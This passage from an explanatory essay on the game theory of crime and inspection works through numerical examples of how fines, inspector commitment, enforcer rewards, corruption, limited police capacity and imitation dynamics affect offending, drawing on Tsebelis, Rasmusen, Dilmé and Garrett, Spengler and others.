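5. **Behaviour settles at the mixed equilibrium.** Offenders and inspectors find the two rates and stay there.

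Tullock (1995), in *Further Comments on Penalty and Crime*, attacked the premise that inspectors respond to crime. He took Tsebelis to believe that the police sabotage the legislature's decisions in order to pursue their own goals. He wrote that this might happen if nobody supervised the police, but that they are supervised.

An officer who leaves a road where people have stopped speeding for one where they still speed is doing what a sensible supervisor would want, so "sabotage" is too strong a word for what the game requires. Supervision would preserve the fine's deterrent effect only if the supervisor kept officers patrolling the first road as often as before, even after they had stopped finding speeders to ticket.

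## Inspectors who commit in advance or play repeatedly

A supervisor who keeps officers on a road where they no longer catch anyone has committed them to an inspection rate. In the inspection game, inspectors cannot commit in this way. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen showed in 1992 that if the policy-maker moves first, payoff irrelevance fails and the fine affects what offenders do.

### Announcing a rate and keeping to it

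So far in the running example, the inspector has gained from catching offenders but lost nothing from the offences themselves. Suppose now that every offence also lowers the inspector's payoff by 10, perhaps because a police chief has to answer for the crime figures. An inspection still lowers the payoff by 5, and catching an offender still raises it by 10.

Without commitment, nobody behaves differently. When an officer decides whether to check a driver, the driver has already chosen whether to offend, and checking cannot undo the loss of 10. Half the population still offends at any fine above 5, but the inspector's average payoff falls from 0 to −5, whether the fine is 6 or 25.

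Suppose the inspector announces an inspection rate and keeps to it. With a fine of 25, a rate of 21 per cent gives an expected fine of 5.25, which is more than the gain of 5, so everyone obeys. The inspections cost about 1 per person, and there are no losses from crime. With a fine of 6, the rate has to be above 83 per cent, which costs about 4.2 per person.

It matters that the inspector can commit to inspecting only a fraction of people. Rasmusen (2005), in *Mixed and Continuous Strategies*, compared three versions of a game between the American tax office and a group of suspect taxpayers. In the first, both sides choose at the same time. In the second, the tax office moves first but can only audit everyone or trust everyone. It audits everyone and nobody cheats, but the audits cost so much that the office does no better than in the first version. In the third, it announces that it will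 audit a random sample, and does better than in the other two. The running example has the same pattern.

| | Fine 6: inspected | Fine 6: crime | Fine 6: inspector's payoff | Fine 25: inspected | Fine 25: crime | Fine 25: inspector's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment | 83% | 50% | −5 | 20% | 50% | −5 |
| Commits to inspecting everyone | 100% | 0 | −5 | 100% | 0 | −5 |
| Commits to a random sample | just over 83% | 0 | −4.2 | just over 20% | 0 | −1 |

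If the inspector commits to inspecting a random sample, the inspection rate is almost the same as without commitment, but crime disappears. Without commitment, half the population has to offend for inspections to be worth their cost. A committed inspector must continue even when nobody offends, and Rasmusen stresses that the tax office must then carry out costly audits of people who have obeyed.

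Full compliance costs k · g/F per person, so a larger fine lowers the cost. A fine of 125 would reduce it to 0.2. This is Becker's case for heavy fines and few inspections, and it works here because the state fixes the inspection rate in advance, as in his model. Dilmé and Garrett (2017), in *Residual Deterrence*, note that economists who followed Becker have typically made the same assumption.

In the table, the larger fine saves money but does not reduce crime, which the smaller fine had already eliminated. When people differ in what they gain from offending, it does both. Suppose again that gains range evenly from 0 to 20. At an announced rate q, the share who offend is x = 1 − qF/20. A caught offence costs the inspector nothing overall, because the reward cancels the loss, so the inspector wants to minimize

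10 · x(1 − q) + 5q,

which is the loss from undetected offences plus the cost of inspections. For fines between 10 and 30, the best rate is q = 1/2 + 5/F. Above 30, the inspector needs only the rate that makes the expected fine 20, the largest gain anyone has.

| Fine | Inspected, no commitment | Crime, no commitment | Inspected, announced rate | Crime, announced rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
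| 20 | 50% | 50% | 75% | 25% |
| 25 | 40% | 50% | 70% | 12.5% |
| 30 | 33% | 50% | 67% | 0 |
| 100 | 10% | 50% | 20% | 0 |

An inspector who commits in advance also inspects less as the fine rises, but cuts back less than one who doesn't commit, so the expected fine goes up and crime goes down.

### Tsebelis on moving in sequence

Tsebelis had considered a version in which the police choose first and claimed that the equilibrium stays the same. He argued that if the police pick an inspection rate above g/F, the public stops offending and the police will want to cut the rate. If they pick a lower rate, everyone offends and the police will want to raise it, which leaves only g/F.

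He called this a Stackelberg equilibrium, after a model of markets in which one firm sets its output first and its rival then adjusts. But the leading firm in that model also wants to change its output afterward. In Rasmusen's numerical version, the leader produces 54 units and the follower responds with 27, at which point the leader would earn more by cutting back to about 40. It profits from leading only because it cannot make that cut, since a follower who expected it would produce more. Tsebelis's police move first but remain free to change their move, so they have not committed to anything. That may be true of many police forces, but it is an assumption about the police and does not follow from the order of moves.

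He also applied his equations to economic sanctions, where the target country acts first and another country then decides whether to punish it. If the punishing country can see a violation, it does not need to inspect. With the payoffs of the running example, it would punish every violation, because the reward of 10 exceeds the cost of 5. The target would foresee a loss of 1 and obey. A fine of 4 would not deter the same target, so the size of the fine matters. The mixed rates return only if the punishing country cannot see what the target has done, and then it makes no difference who went first.

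Avenhaus and colleagues thought leadership suited inspectors, who can announce a strategy and stick to it, but not someone planning to break the law. Leshem and Tabbach (2012), in *Commitment versus Flexibility in Enforcement Games*, replied that offenders can lead by acting first, without announcing anything. An oil spill or a theft is visible and irreversible, and the authorities decide afterwards how hard to investigate. In their model, offences vary in size, and solving a case also repairs some of the harm, so the authorities have a reason to investigate even if they haven't promised to. Offenders keep their offences small to avoid attracting attention. Leshem and Tabbach suggest that this may explain the tacit truces that people often suspect between police and organized crime.

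In their analysis, offending is lower when either side moves first than when both choose at once, and a heavier sanction reduces it further whichever side leads. Committing in advance isn't always better for the authorities, because promising the same level of investigation for every offence wastes effort on small ones. If the sanction is low, the promise deters little and they do better to wait and respond. They do better to commit when extra investigation is cheap. Authorities who wait will then investigate large offences hard and small ones hardly at all, so an offender can get them to investigate much less by offending only slightly less.

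### Inspectors who profit from crime

Committing to an inspection rate in advance reduces crime only if the inspector wants less crime. The original inspector earns 10 for a catch and loses nothing from crime. With a fine of 25, announcing a rate of 21 per cent would stop all offending, and the inspector would lose about 1 per person. Announcing 19 per cent would make offending profitable, so everyone would offend, every inspection would yield a catch, and the inspector would earn about 1 per person. The inspector would therefore choose 19 per cent, and crime would rise to 100 per cent, from 50 per cent without commitment. This inspector would also prefer a smaller fine. At a fine of 6, people still offend when the inspection rate is 83 per cent, and the inspector earns more than 4 per person.

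Most enforcers probably have mixed motives. If L is the inspector's loss from each offence, a committed inspector prefers to deter people when

L > r · g/F.

With a loss of 10, a reward of 10 and a fine of 6, the right-hand side is 8.3, which is below the loss, so the inspector deters everyone. If the reward rises to 15, the right-hand side becomes 12.5. The inspector then does better by announcing a rate just too low to deter anyone, which loses 1.7 per person, than by deterring everyone, which loses 4.2. The higher reward raises crime from zero to 100 per cent, whereas without commitment it would cut crime from 50 to 33 per cent. Tsebelis's advice to reward inspectors more generously can therefore backfire if they can commit. A large fine guards against this, because at a fine of 25 the reward would have to exceed 50 before the inspector preferred to let people offend.

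### What makes a promise believable

An inspector who has stopped all crime pays for inspections that find nothing. Drivers know that cutting them would save money immediately, so they need some reason to believe the inspections will continue.

An inspector can make a commitment to inspect more believable by spending the money beforehand. Most of the cost of a speed camera comes before the first driver passes it, and the camera works whether or not anyone is speeding. A tax office can publish its audit rates so that outsiders can check whether it has kept its word. Leshem and Tabbach mention that an authority can also bind itself through contracts with employees.

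Arms control inspectors can rely on agreed procedures. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, found that if the inspector tells the other side the safeguards procedures in advance, the other side complies under reasonable assumptions.

An announced schedule helps even Dresher's inspector, who has one visit in two days. Suppose the other country can cheat once. If she misses the violation, the country gains 1 and she loses 1. If she detects it, the country loses 1 and she loses one half. When she goes on the first day one time in three, the country does equally well by cheating at once or by waiting to see whether she uses up her visit. Without commitment, it cheats on the first day two times in three, and she loses two-thirds on average. If she commits to going on the first day slightly more often than one time in three, the country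 waits. It then cheats on the second day only if she has already used her visit, and her average loss falls to about one-third. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) proves a general result of this kind for any number of visits and periods, and credits the idea of inspector leadership to Michael Maschler in 1966.

According to *Inspector Leadership*, a book chapter on verification, inspected parties in practice obey the rules in the vast majority of cases. This fits well with inspectors announcing their inspection rate in advance, but it could also happen in an ordinary mixed equilibrium, where the crime rate is tiny if a catch is worth a hundred times the cost of an inspection.

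Several things weaken commitment. Dilmé and Garrett point out that policy-makers usually delegate enforcement to agencies with aims of their own, and that potential offenders may not believe announcements about enforcement. Their example is a trade journal that judges competition authorities by their successful prosecutions. An authority that had deterred every cartel would have no prosecutions to report. Similarly, inspectors who never find anything are an obvious target for budget cuts. If patrols are hard to observe, police can also break a promise about them for some time before drivers notice.

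### Meeting again and again

Police forces deal with the same public for years, which supports Bianco's case for using a repeated game. They may keep an expensive promise because of the consequences of breaking it.

Suppose the inspector who loses 10 from every offence has announced an inspection rate high enough that everyone obeys. Drivers can see the actual rate. If it ever falls below the announced one, they stop believing the announcement, and both sides return permanently to the mixed equilibrium. With a fine of 25, an inspector who stops inspecting for one period saves 1 but then gets −5 per period instead of −1, so the first period of lost trust outweighs the saving. With a fine of 6, the inspector saves 4.2 and then loses only 0.8 per period, so the losses take five periods to match the saving. A police chief who expects to leave in three periods would therefore keep the promise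 at the larger fine and break it at the smaller one. A larger fine makes the promise more credible and reduces the inspection needed to keep it.

This reasoning applies only if the inspector cares about crime and the public can see the inspection rate. Dilmé and Garrett studied a regulator who wants only convictions and faces a new firm in each period. Only past convictions are public. In the simplest form of this game, the two sides repeat the one-shot equilibrium and a conviction has no effect on later offending, so repetition alone does not overturn Tsebelis's result.

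Repetition can also produce more than one stable outcome. In another version of Dilmé and Garrett's model, the regulator gains nothing from convictions and cares only about preventing offences. If firms respond to a conviction by offending less for a while, the regulator has a reason to seek convictions, provided it values the future enough. But if firms ignore convictions, the regulator has no reason to inspect, so it never does and every firm offends. Both patterns are equilibria, so the same regulator could end up with either.

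### Convictions that deter for a while

Dilmé and Garrett mainly study residual deterrence, the criminologist Lawrence Sherman's term for a fall in offending that outlasts a period of active enforcement. They explain it by the cost of starting inspections. For example, when the US Federal Trade Commission began to pursue privacy offences by large companies in the late 2000s, it had to pay for a new forensics laboratory, experts and equipment.

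An earlier version of *Residual Deterrence* (Dilmé and Garrett 2015) works out what this implies for fines. The regulator pays a cost each time it starts or stops inspecting, and firms see only convictions. Suppose that an inspection costs 5 per period, a conviction is worth 50 to the regulator, and starting and stopping cost 10 each. Suppose also that the regulator cares about the future almost as much as the present. After a conviction, no firm offends for four periods. That is just long enough to make the regulator indifferent between inspecting throughout, which costs 20, and stopping and resuming later, which also costs 20. The regulator stops just often enough to keep the chance of an inspection at g/F, which makes firms indifferent between offending and complying. After the four periods, firms offend one time in six until the next conviction.

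A permanently higher fine lowers the inspection rate needed to keep firms indifferent, so convictions become rarer and quiet spells less frequent. It does not change the length of the quiet spells or the offence rate between them.

| | Fine 6 | Fine 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection rate | 83% | 20% |
| Quiet periods after a conviction | 4 | 4 |
| Offence rate at other times | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Average periods between convictions | 11 | 34 |
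| Long-run offence rate | 10.7% | 14.7% |

Because of the costs of starting and stopping, quadrupling the fine raises long-run crime by more than a third. Without them, the offence rate would be 10 per cent at either fine.

In equilibrium, an unexpected rise in the fine from 6 to 25 stops all offending for four periods, after which offending returns. Just before the rise, firms think that the regulator is probably inspecting. At the new fine, an inspection rate of 20 per cent is enough to deter them, so the regulator has to become much more likely to stop inspecting. Stopping is costly, so the regulator will do it only if it expects few offences in the next few periods. Anyone who judged the new fine by those four periods would conclude that it reduces offending, when in the long run it increases it.

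In this version, firms offend less after a conviction even though inspection is no more likely than usual, which is an odd way for deterrence to work. The 2017 version is more natural. Firms differ in what they gain from offending, and they learn from a conviction that the regulator was active in the last period. They rightly think inspection is more likely than usual, so fewer of them offend. As time passes without another conviction, they come to suspect that the regulator is no longer active, and offending returns to its old level.

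The field studies that Dilmé and Garrett cite show similar patterns. American bakeries cut their mark-ups after the Justice Department prosecuted price-fixing. Paper mills broke water pollution rules less often after regulators fined other mills nearby, and drink-driving fell after police crackdowns. These studies are about enforcement actions, not the size of fines, so they support residual deterrence but don't test whether larger fines increase offending. Another, simpler explanation is that people give too much weight to recent events. For at least a month after a police crackdown in the Georgetown area, residents still believed that offenders were more likely to be caught. Dilmé and Garrett think that residents could not know the crackdown had ended, but a vivid memory of the arrests would have had the same effect.

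Their work also gives a reason to be cautious about publicizing inspections. If the agency cares only about convictions and makes decisions often, disclosing every past inspection leads to more long-run offending than disclosing only convictions. A firm that knows the regulator is active immediately offends less, so the regulator has little chance to recover its start-up costs and will begin inspecting only when offending is already high. Disclosing past inspections is therefore very different from committing to future ones.

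The 2015 result about fines depends on the regulator saving money when it isn't inspecting, so that a larger fine leads to fewer inspections overall. Dilmé and Garrett expect the opposite result if the regulator must always be inspecting somewhere and only chooses which industry to visit. Raising the fine in every industry would then leave the total amount of inspection unchanged and reduce offending in the long run.

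## Enforcers' rewards, limited capacity and graded offences

The equilibrium crime rate k/r does not depend on the fine because the inspector in the running example earns 10 for a catch whether the offender owes 6 or 25. Some enforcers gain more from a larger fine. For example, a tax office may be judged on the revenue it recovers, and a parking company may keep part of each ticket.

### Rewards that rise with the fine

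Suppose inspectors receive 40 per cent of every fine, so that r = 0.4F, and an inspection still costs 5. The equilibrium crime rate is then

x* = k/(0.4F) = 12.5/F.

| Fine | Inspector's reward | Inspection rate | Crime rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 | 20% | 50% |
| 50 | 20 | 10% | 25% |
| 100 | 40 | 5% | 12.5% |

When the enforcer's reward is proportional to the fine, doubling the fine from 25 to 50 halves crime. The inspection rate still falls to g/F, so an offender faces the same expected fine of 5. Crime falls because the larger reward makes inspection worthwhile even when there are fewer offenders. The effect is weaker if only part of the reward depends on the fine. With a reward of 5 plus 20 per cent of the fine, the same doubling cuts crime from 50 to 33 per cent.

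Corruption can link an officer's reward to the fine even where the law does not. Suppose an officer who catches someone can take a bribe instead of writing a ticket. With a fine of 25, the offender will pay up to 25, and the officer will accept anything above the official reward of 10. If they split the difference, the bribe is 17.5 and the crime rate is 5/17.5, or 29 per cent. With a fine of 50, the bribe is 30 and the crime rate is 17 per cent.

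A campaign against corruption can then increase ordinary crime. If officers expect to lose 5 by taking a bribe, the bribe at a fine of 25 rises to 20, but they expect to keep only 15 of it, and crime rises to 33 per cent. If they expect to lose 15 or more, no bribe leaves both sides better off, so officers go back to writing tickets for a reward of 10, and half the population offends again.

A heavier fine can also reduce the inspector's reward for catching an offender. Offenders may contest large fines in court, and courts may be reluctant to convict, as Becker suggested. If the extra work reduces the inspector's reward by 0.1 for each unit of fine above 25, a fine of 50 leaves a reward of 7.5, and crime rises to 67 per cent.

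Pradiptyo (2007) rebuilt Tsebelis's game in *Does Punishment Matter?* and found that the severity of punishment may affect offending after all, though less reliably than rewards for people without a criminal record. His comparison holds only if the authority keeps its level of enforcement fixed, which is a major limitation because Tsebelis's main claim is that the authority will change it.

According to Weissing and Ostrom, whether a change in a player's payoffs affects that player's behaviour depends on how the player is linked to the others, including those in a similar position. Tsebelis's drivers are not linked to one another, since one driver's speeding neither helps nor hinders another's. Some crimes, however, need two offenders who depend on each other.

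### A crime that takes two people

Spengler (2012), in *Endogenising Detection in an Asymmetric Penalties Corruption Game*, modelled bribery with three players. A briber decides whether to pay an official for a favour, such as a government contract. The official always keeps the money and then decides whether to grant the favour. An inspector decides whether to check, and gains more from catching a completed deal than from catching a bribe that bought nothing. The official benefits from keeping her side of the bargain, because she lives among people who expect favours to be returned.

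In an illustration with made-up payoffs, the favour is worth 10 to the briber and the bribe is 4. Returning the favour is worth 2 to the official. If the inspector finds out, the official pays a penalty of 10 and the briber pays 5. An inspection costs 5, and the inspector earns 20 for finding a completed deal and 10 for finding a bribe alone.

In equilibrium, the official, the briber and the inspector are each indifferent between their options. The official is indifferent when the inspection rate times her penalty equals 2, so inspectors check 20 per cent of cases. The briber then expects to lose the bribe of 4 plus 1 in penalties, so he is indifferent when officials return the favour for half of all bribes. The inspector's indifference determines how many people offer bribes.

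| | Inspection rate | Officials who return the favour | People who offer bribes | Completed deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Briber's penalty 5, official's penalty 10 | 20% | 50% | 33% | 16.7% |
| Briber's penalty doubled to 10 | 20% | 60% | 31% | 18.8% |
| Official's penalty doubled to 20 | 10% | 45% | 34% | 15.5% |

Doubling the briber's penalty reduces the number of bribes but increases the number of completed deals. The official's payoffs determine the inspection rate, so it cannot fall to compensate the briber, who will keep offering bribes only if officials return the favour more often. Bribery might drop at first, leading inspectors to lose interest and officials to feel safer returning favours, which would make bribery attractive again. Doubling the official's penalty reduces the number of completed deals, although slightly more people offer bribes.

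Spengler therefore recommends the heaviest penalties for officials who return favours and the lightest for bribers. German law sets the same maximum penalties for giving and taking bribes. Earlier work by Lambsdorff and Nell recommended severe penalties for both bribing and returning the favour, but it treated the probability of detection as fixed.

Tsebelis's result holds as a special case. If officials always return the favour because their own penalty is low, the briber and the inspector play the ordinary inspection game. In the illustration, they also play it once the briber's penalty reaches 30. A quarter of people then offer bribes, officials complete every deal, and heavier penalties for bribers reduce inspections but not bribery.

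The advice to go easy on bribers depends on all three players being exactly indifferent, a demanding assumption for people who meet rarely and in secret. Spengler later ran a pilot laboratory test of a simple three-player corruption game (*Detection and Deterrence in the Economics of Corruption*, 2014). Participants' average behaviour matched the theory only in part, and their individual play did not match it.

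### Superiors who see only the number of catches

Tullock's objection to Tsebelis was that the police have supervisors. Supervision may not help much if the supervisor knows only how many offenders the police have caught. Buechel and Muehlheusser (2014), in *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, studied an authority that cannot observe the inspection rate or the crime rate and pays an inspector according to the number of offenders caught. Their examples include doping in sport, parking violations and drug dealing.

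Take a population whose gains range evenly from 0 to 20, facing a fine of 25.

| Inspection rate | Expected fine | Crime rate | People caught, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 75% | 15 |
| 40% | 10 | 50% | 20 |
| 60% | 15 | 25% | 15 |

An inspector can catch 15 people in every hundred by checking either a fifth or three-fifths of the population. The lower rate leaves most offenders at large, while the higher rate deters most people and catches most of those who still offend. The authority sees 15 catches and pays the same either way, and inspections take effort, so the inspector chooses the lower rate. No payment scheme based on catches, however generous, can induce an inspection rate above 40 per cent, where the number of catches peaks, so crime under such a scheme cannot fall below 50 per cent.

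A larger fine does not reduce crime here. At a fine of 50, catches peak at an inspection rate of 20 per cent, where the expected fine is again 10 and half the population offends. At a fine of 100, they peak at 10 per cent, with the same crime rate. Buechel and Muehlheusser show that the lowest achievable crime rate does not depend on the fine for a family of distributions that includes this even spread.

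They also claim that deterrence may fall as the fine rises, but their model does not bear this out. Let z be the expected fine, qF, and let G(z) be the share of people whose gain is z or less. The number of catches is

q · (1 − G(qF)) = z · (1 − G(z)) / F.

The fine appears in the formula for catches only as a divisor, so raising it reduces catches by the same proportion at every value of z and does not change the expected fine at which catches peak. An authority that can choose any payment scheme can therefore deter at least as much crime with the larger fine as with the smaller one, though often no more.

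Their argument is stronger when the comparison is between populations. They treat a punishment as relatively severe for people with little to gain from crime, and such people can end up offending more. The fine is still 25. In one town, half the people gain 4 from the offence and half gain 20. An inspector who checks just under 80 per cent of people deters the first half and catches nearly 40 in every hundred, which is the largest possible catch. In another town, half gain 4 and half gain 6. The largest catch, nearly 16 in every hundred, comes from checking just under 16 per cent of people, and at that rate everyone offends. The town with the weaker temptation has twice as much crime, because its inspector would catch fewer people if he deterred anybody.

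All this assumes an inspector who doesn't mind crime. Buechel and Muehlheusser also consider inspectors who want less of it. Their example has a fine of 1 and gains spread evenly between 0 and 1. If L is the inspector's loss when everyone offends, r the payment per catch and c · q² the cost of inspecting at rate q, the inspector's best rate is

q = (r + L) / (2(r + c)).

The table sets c at 1 and compares an indifferent inspector, whose L is zero, with a motivated one, whose L is 1.5.

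| Payment per catch | Indifferent inspector: inspection rate | Indifferent inspector: crime rate | Motivated inspector: inspection rate | Motivated inspector: crime rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 75% | 25% |
| 1 | 25% | 75% | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| 4 | 40% | 60% | 55% | 45% |

Both inspectors catch more people when the bounty rises. The indifferent inspector checks more, while the motivated one checks less so that there are more offenders to catch. A bounty that improves policing in one department could therefore make it worse in another. Enforcement can also be excessive, since a motivated inspector may eliminate minor parking offences that a city would rather tolerate.

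Besides payment per catch, reprimands can influence officers' behaviour. *How policing incentives affect crime, measurement, and justice* (Adamson and Rentschler, 2025) reports an experiment in which stronger reprimands for punishing the innocent reduced false punishments but did not change the amount of crime.

### Offences that come in degrees

In the basic game, people either break the rule or obey it, but a real driver can go 5 km/h over the limit or 50. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen thought it more realistic to let offenders choose how much crime to commit, and police how much effort to spend, on a continuous scale. In that version of the game, the fine does affect crime.

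They explained the intuition with a shopper who finds apples too expensive. If the shop sells apples only in lots of 50, the shopper may still buy none when the price falls, but if it sells them singly, the shopper might buy two or three. Likewise, an offender with only two options may not react to a moderate change in the fine, while one with many options can adjust a little.

Suppose each driver chooses how far to exceed the speed limit. To a driver already going y km/h over, one more km/h is worth 10 − y. The fine is F for each km/h over the limit, so at an inspection rate of q the driver stops speeding up when 10 − y = qF. The inspector earns 1 for each km/h over the limit that an inspection uncovers.

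The result depends on the inspector's costs. In the first version below, each additional inspection costs more than the last, perhaps because officers have to work overtime. Checking a share q of drivers costs 10q² per driver, so the inspector's best rate is y/20. In the second version, every inspection costs 5.

| Fine per km/h | Rising cost: speed over the limit | Rising cost: inspection rate | Constant cost: speed over the limit | Constant cost: inspection rate |
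|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 km/h | 25% | 5 km/h | 25% |
| 60 | 2.5 km/h | 12.5% | 5 km/h | 8.3% |
| 180 | 1 km/h | 5% | 5 km/h | 2.8% |

If each additional inspection costs more than the last, tripling the fine to 60 halves speeding. Inspectors respond by checking fewer drivers, which undoes part of the deterrence. If they had kept checking a quarter of drivers, the higher fine would have ended speeding. If every inspection costs the same, drivers exceed the limit by 5 km/h whatever the fine, because that is the only speed at which an inspection is just worth its cost.

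In his 1993 reply, Tsebelis attributed the disagreement to the non-linear payoffs that Hirshleifer and Rasmusen had used, since his own model with multiple strategies still found that even large changes in penalties did not affect offending. He was right that letting drivers choose any speed isn't enough to make the fine matter. But his result requires every inspection to cost the same, and the cost rises when police have to pay overtime or take detectives off other cases.

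When both sides have only a few options, the outcome also depends on which options those are. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen ran numerical simulations comparing a continuous game with versions that allowed only a few choices. If one pair of choices lay close to the continuous equilibrium and the others far away, both sides usually settled on fixed choices. If all the pairs lay about equally far from it, both sides usually randomized, and small changes in the fine had no effect on crime.

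Franckx (2002), in *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices*, tried to settle the dispute with a model in which firms choose among several levels of spending on compliance, such as pollution control. Each level below the legal standard has its own fine. The agency cannot commit to an inspection rate and does not keep the fines. Its reward for catching a firm is larger when the firm has spent less.

Suppose full compliance costs a firm 10, half-compliance costs it 5, and an inspection costs the agency 5. Catching a firm that has spent nothing is worth 20 to the agency, but catching a half-compliant firm is worth only 4, which is less than the inspection costs. The fine for half-compliance is 24.

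| Fine for spending nothing | Inspection rate | Firms that comply fully | Firms that comply by half | Firms that spend nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 25% | 75% | 0 | 25% |
| 44 | 23% | 75% | 0 | 25% |
| 60 | 14% | 0 | 94% | 6% |

Raising the fine for the worst offence from 40 to 44 only reduces inspections, as Tsebelis predicted. Raising it to 60 also changes which offences firms commit. Inspections become so rare that the expected fine for half-compliance drops to 3.3. A half-compliant firm then expects to pay 8.3 in total, compared with 10 for a fully compliant firm, so no firm complies fully. The worst offence also becomes much rarer, because the agency needs only a few firms that spend nothing on compliance to make inspections worthwhile.

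Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm each offence does. If half the spending removes half the pollution, total pollution rises from 25 to 53 per cent of what it would be without controls. The switch occurs when the fine for spending nothing passes 48, which is twice the fine for half-compliance. A legislature could avoid it by raising both fines together, which would change only the inspection rate.

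Franckx concluded that both sides had been partly right. When people are choosing between two options, small changes in fines alter the inspection rate but not how often people choose each option. Sufficiently large changes can move people to a different set of offences. However large the fines, some people always offend in an equilibrium of this kind. As in the basic game, the fine also has to be large enough to deter at all. If the fine for spending nothing were 8, every firm would spend nothing and pay the fine.

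### Police with too little time

With a fine of 6, the police in the running example have to check 83 per cent of the population, which few forces could manage.

Suppose the gains from crime in a city are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and the police can check at most 20 per cent of people. An inspection is worth its cost when at least 20 per cent of people offend, so k/r is 20 per cent. The expected fine has to be 8 for crime to fall to that level.

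| Fine | Inspection rate the police would choose with unlimited time | Actual inspection rate | Crime rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| 25 | 32% | 20% | 50% |
| 40 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 50 | 16% | 16% | 20% |
| 100 | 8% | 8% | 20% |

Up to a fine of 40, the police would like to inspect more than they can, so the inspection rate stays at its maximum and a heavier fine reduces crime exactly as in the classical model. Above 40, they have spare capacity and respond to a heavier fine by inspecting less. Crime stays at 20 per cent however high the fine goes.

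Hiring more officers reduces crime only up to the same limit. At a fine of 25, raising the maximum inspection rate from 20 to 30 per cent cuts crime from 50 to 25 per cent, and raising it to 32 per cent cuts crime to 20 per cent. Officers hired beyond that point would find too few offenders to make inspections worthwhile.

When police deal with several offences at once, a heavier fine for one can reduce another. The officer in the earlier example can check for speeding or illegal parking at a cost of 5 and earns 20 for a catch. A driver gains 5 from speeding and 4 from illegal parking, and the fines are 6 and 20. To deter both offences, the officer would have to check for speeding 83 per cent of the time and for illegal parking 20 per cent of the time, which is more time than the officer has. Nobody obeys, and half of the drivers speed while the other half park illegally. If the city doubles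 the parking fine to 40, the officer needs to check for illegal parking only 10 per cent of the time, which leaves enough time to deter speeding. Half of the drivers now obey, a quarter speed and a quarter park illegally, so the higher parking fine has halved speeding as well as illegal parking.

Inspection records could help tell the two situations apart. If stretched police face a population that responds to a heavier fine, they carry out the same number of inspections, but a smaller share uncover an offence. In the city with gains from 0 to 10, that share falls from 50 to 20 per cent as the fine rises from 25 to 40. Once the police have time to spare, a heavier fine reduces the number of inspections instead, and the share stays at 20 per cent. Ticket counts would not help, because they fall in both cases.

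## Crime and inspection when people learn by imitation

The calculations so far assume that offenders and inspectors reach the mixed equilibrium rates and stay there. Hardly any driver has worked out g/F, and few officers know k/r, so this assumption depends on people being able to reach those rates without calculating them.

### Choices that only look random

A player in a mixed equilibrium is indifferent between the options, and so has no reason to choose them at the equilibrium rates. Chiarini and Marzano (2016), in *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?*, make this point about tax evasion. If the tax office audits at its equilibrium rate, a taxpayer does equally well by evading, paying or choosing between the two at random. But real tax evaders decide by weighing the gain against the risk, perhaps with an accountant's help, rather than at random.

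John Harsanyi proposed a solution in 1973 that game theorists call purification. He supposed that each player's payoffs vary slightly for reasons the other players cannot see. One driver is a little later for work than another, and one officer is a little more tired. Each of them then has a definite best choice, but it looks random to anyone who doesn't know the private reasons. As the private differences shrink, the share of people choosing each option approaches the rate in the mixed equilibrium.

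Suppose that drivers' gains and inspectors' costs in the running example are spread evenly between 4 and 6, instead of all being exactly 5. A driver offends if their own gain exceeds the expected fine, and an inspector checks if their own cost is below the expected reward, so nobody randomizes.

| Fine | Inspection rate, gains and costs from 4 to 6 | Crime rate, gains and costs from 4 to 6 | Crime rate, gains and costs from 4.9 to 5.1 |
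|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 81% | 56% | 51% |
| 25 | 20% | 44% | 49% |
| 50 | 10% | 42% | 49% |

With the wider spread, a heavier fine reduces crime somewhat. Fewer inspections are needed, so only the inspectors with the lowest costs carry them out, and they find inspecting worthwhile at a lower crime rate. This is the effect of rising inspection costs again. If the drivers differed but the inspectors did not, crime would be exactly 50 per cent at every fine.

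Chiarini and Marzano conclude that Tsebelis's result is misleading and that tough penalties do deter tax evasion. As Rasmusen had pointed out, offenders needn't randomize, but purification leads to the same equilibrium rates, so it cannot be why penalties work. Penalties work in their game because the tax office collects the fine, so a larger fine increases its reward for catching an evader. If the tax due is 100 and an audit costs 30, doubling the surcharge for evasion from 50 to 100 per cent cuts the share of evaders from 20 to 15 per cent.

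In their account, a taxpayer's private information includes how likely the penalty is to be enforced. Italy made tax evasion a crime in 1982, under a law nicknamed "handcuffs to the dodgers". Hundreds of thousands of complaints, many about trivial errors, swamped the prosecutors. Governments have also granted at least 26 amnesties since 1973. Few evaders went to prison, so taxpayers expected a penalty far below the one in the law.

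### Copying whoever does better

Even with purification, drivers have to know the inspection rate. Imitation requires less. Suppose that from time to time a driver compares notes with another driver, chosen at random, and may copy the other's behaviour if it has paid better. The larger the difference in payoff, the more likely the driver is to switch. Inspectors learn from one another in the same way. In large populations, the crime rate x and the inspection rate q then follow the replicator equations, which biologists use to describe natural selection:

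dx/dt = x(1 − x)(g − qF)

dq/dt = q(1 − q)(xr − k)

The left side of each equation is how fast the rate changes. The term x(1 − x) reflects how often an offender and a law-abiding person meet. It is largest when half the population offends, and zero when everyone behaves alike, because there is nobody different to copy. The term g − qF is the average advantage of offending over obeying, so crime spreads when it is positive and shrinks when it is negative. The second equation works the same way for inspectors, with xr − k as the average advantage of inspecting.

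The crime and inspection rates stay constant at the mixed equilibrium, where the two advantages are zero. But a population that starts anywhere else, with some people choosing each option, circles around the equilibrium without reaching it. With a fine of 25, the equilibrium is 50 per cent crime and 20 per cent inspection. The table shows a population that starts with an inspection rate below 20 per cent.

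| Crime rate | Inspection rate | Average payoff from offending | Average payoff from inspecting | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | +2.5 | 0 | Crime rises |
| 72% | 20% | 0 | +2.2 | Inspections rise |
| 50% | 33% | −3.4 | 0 | Crime falls |
| 28% | 20% | 0 | −2.2 | Inspections fall |

After the last row, the population returns to the first and the cycle repeats. The reason is that the quantity

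q^g · (1 − q)^(F − g) · x^k · (1 − x)^(r − k)

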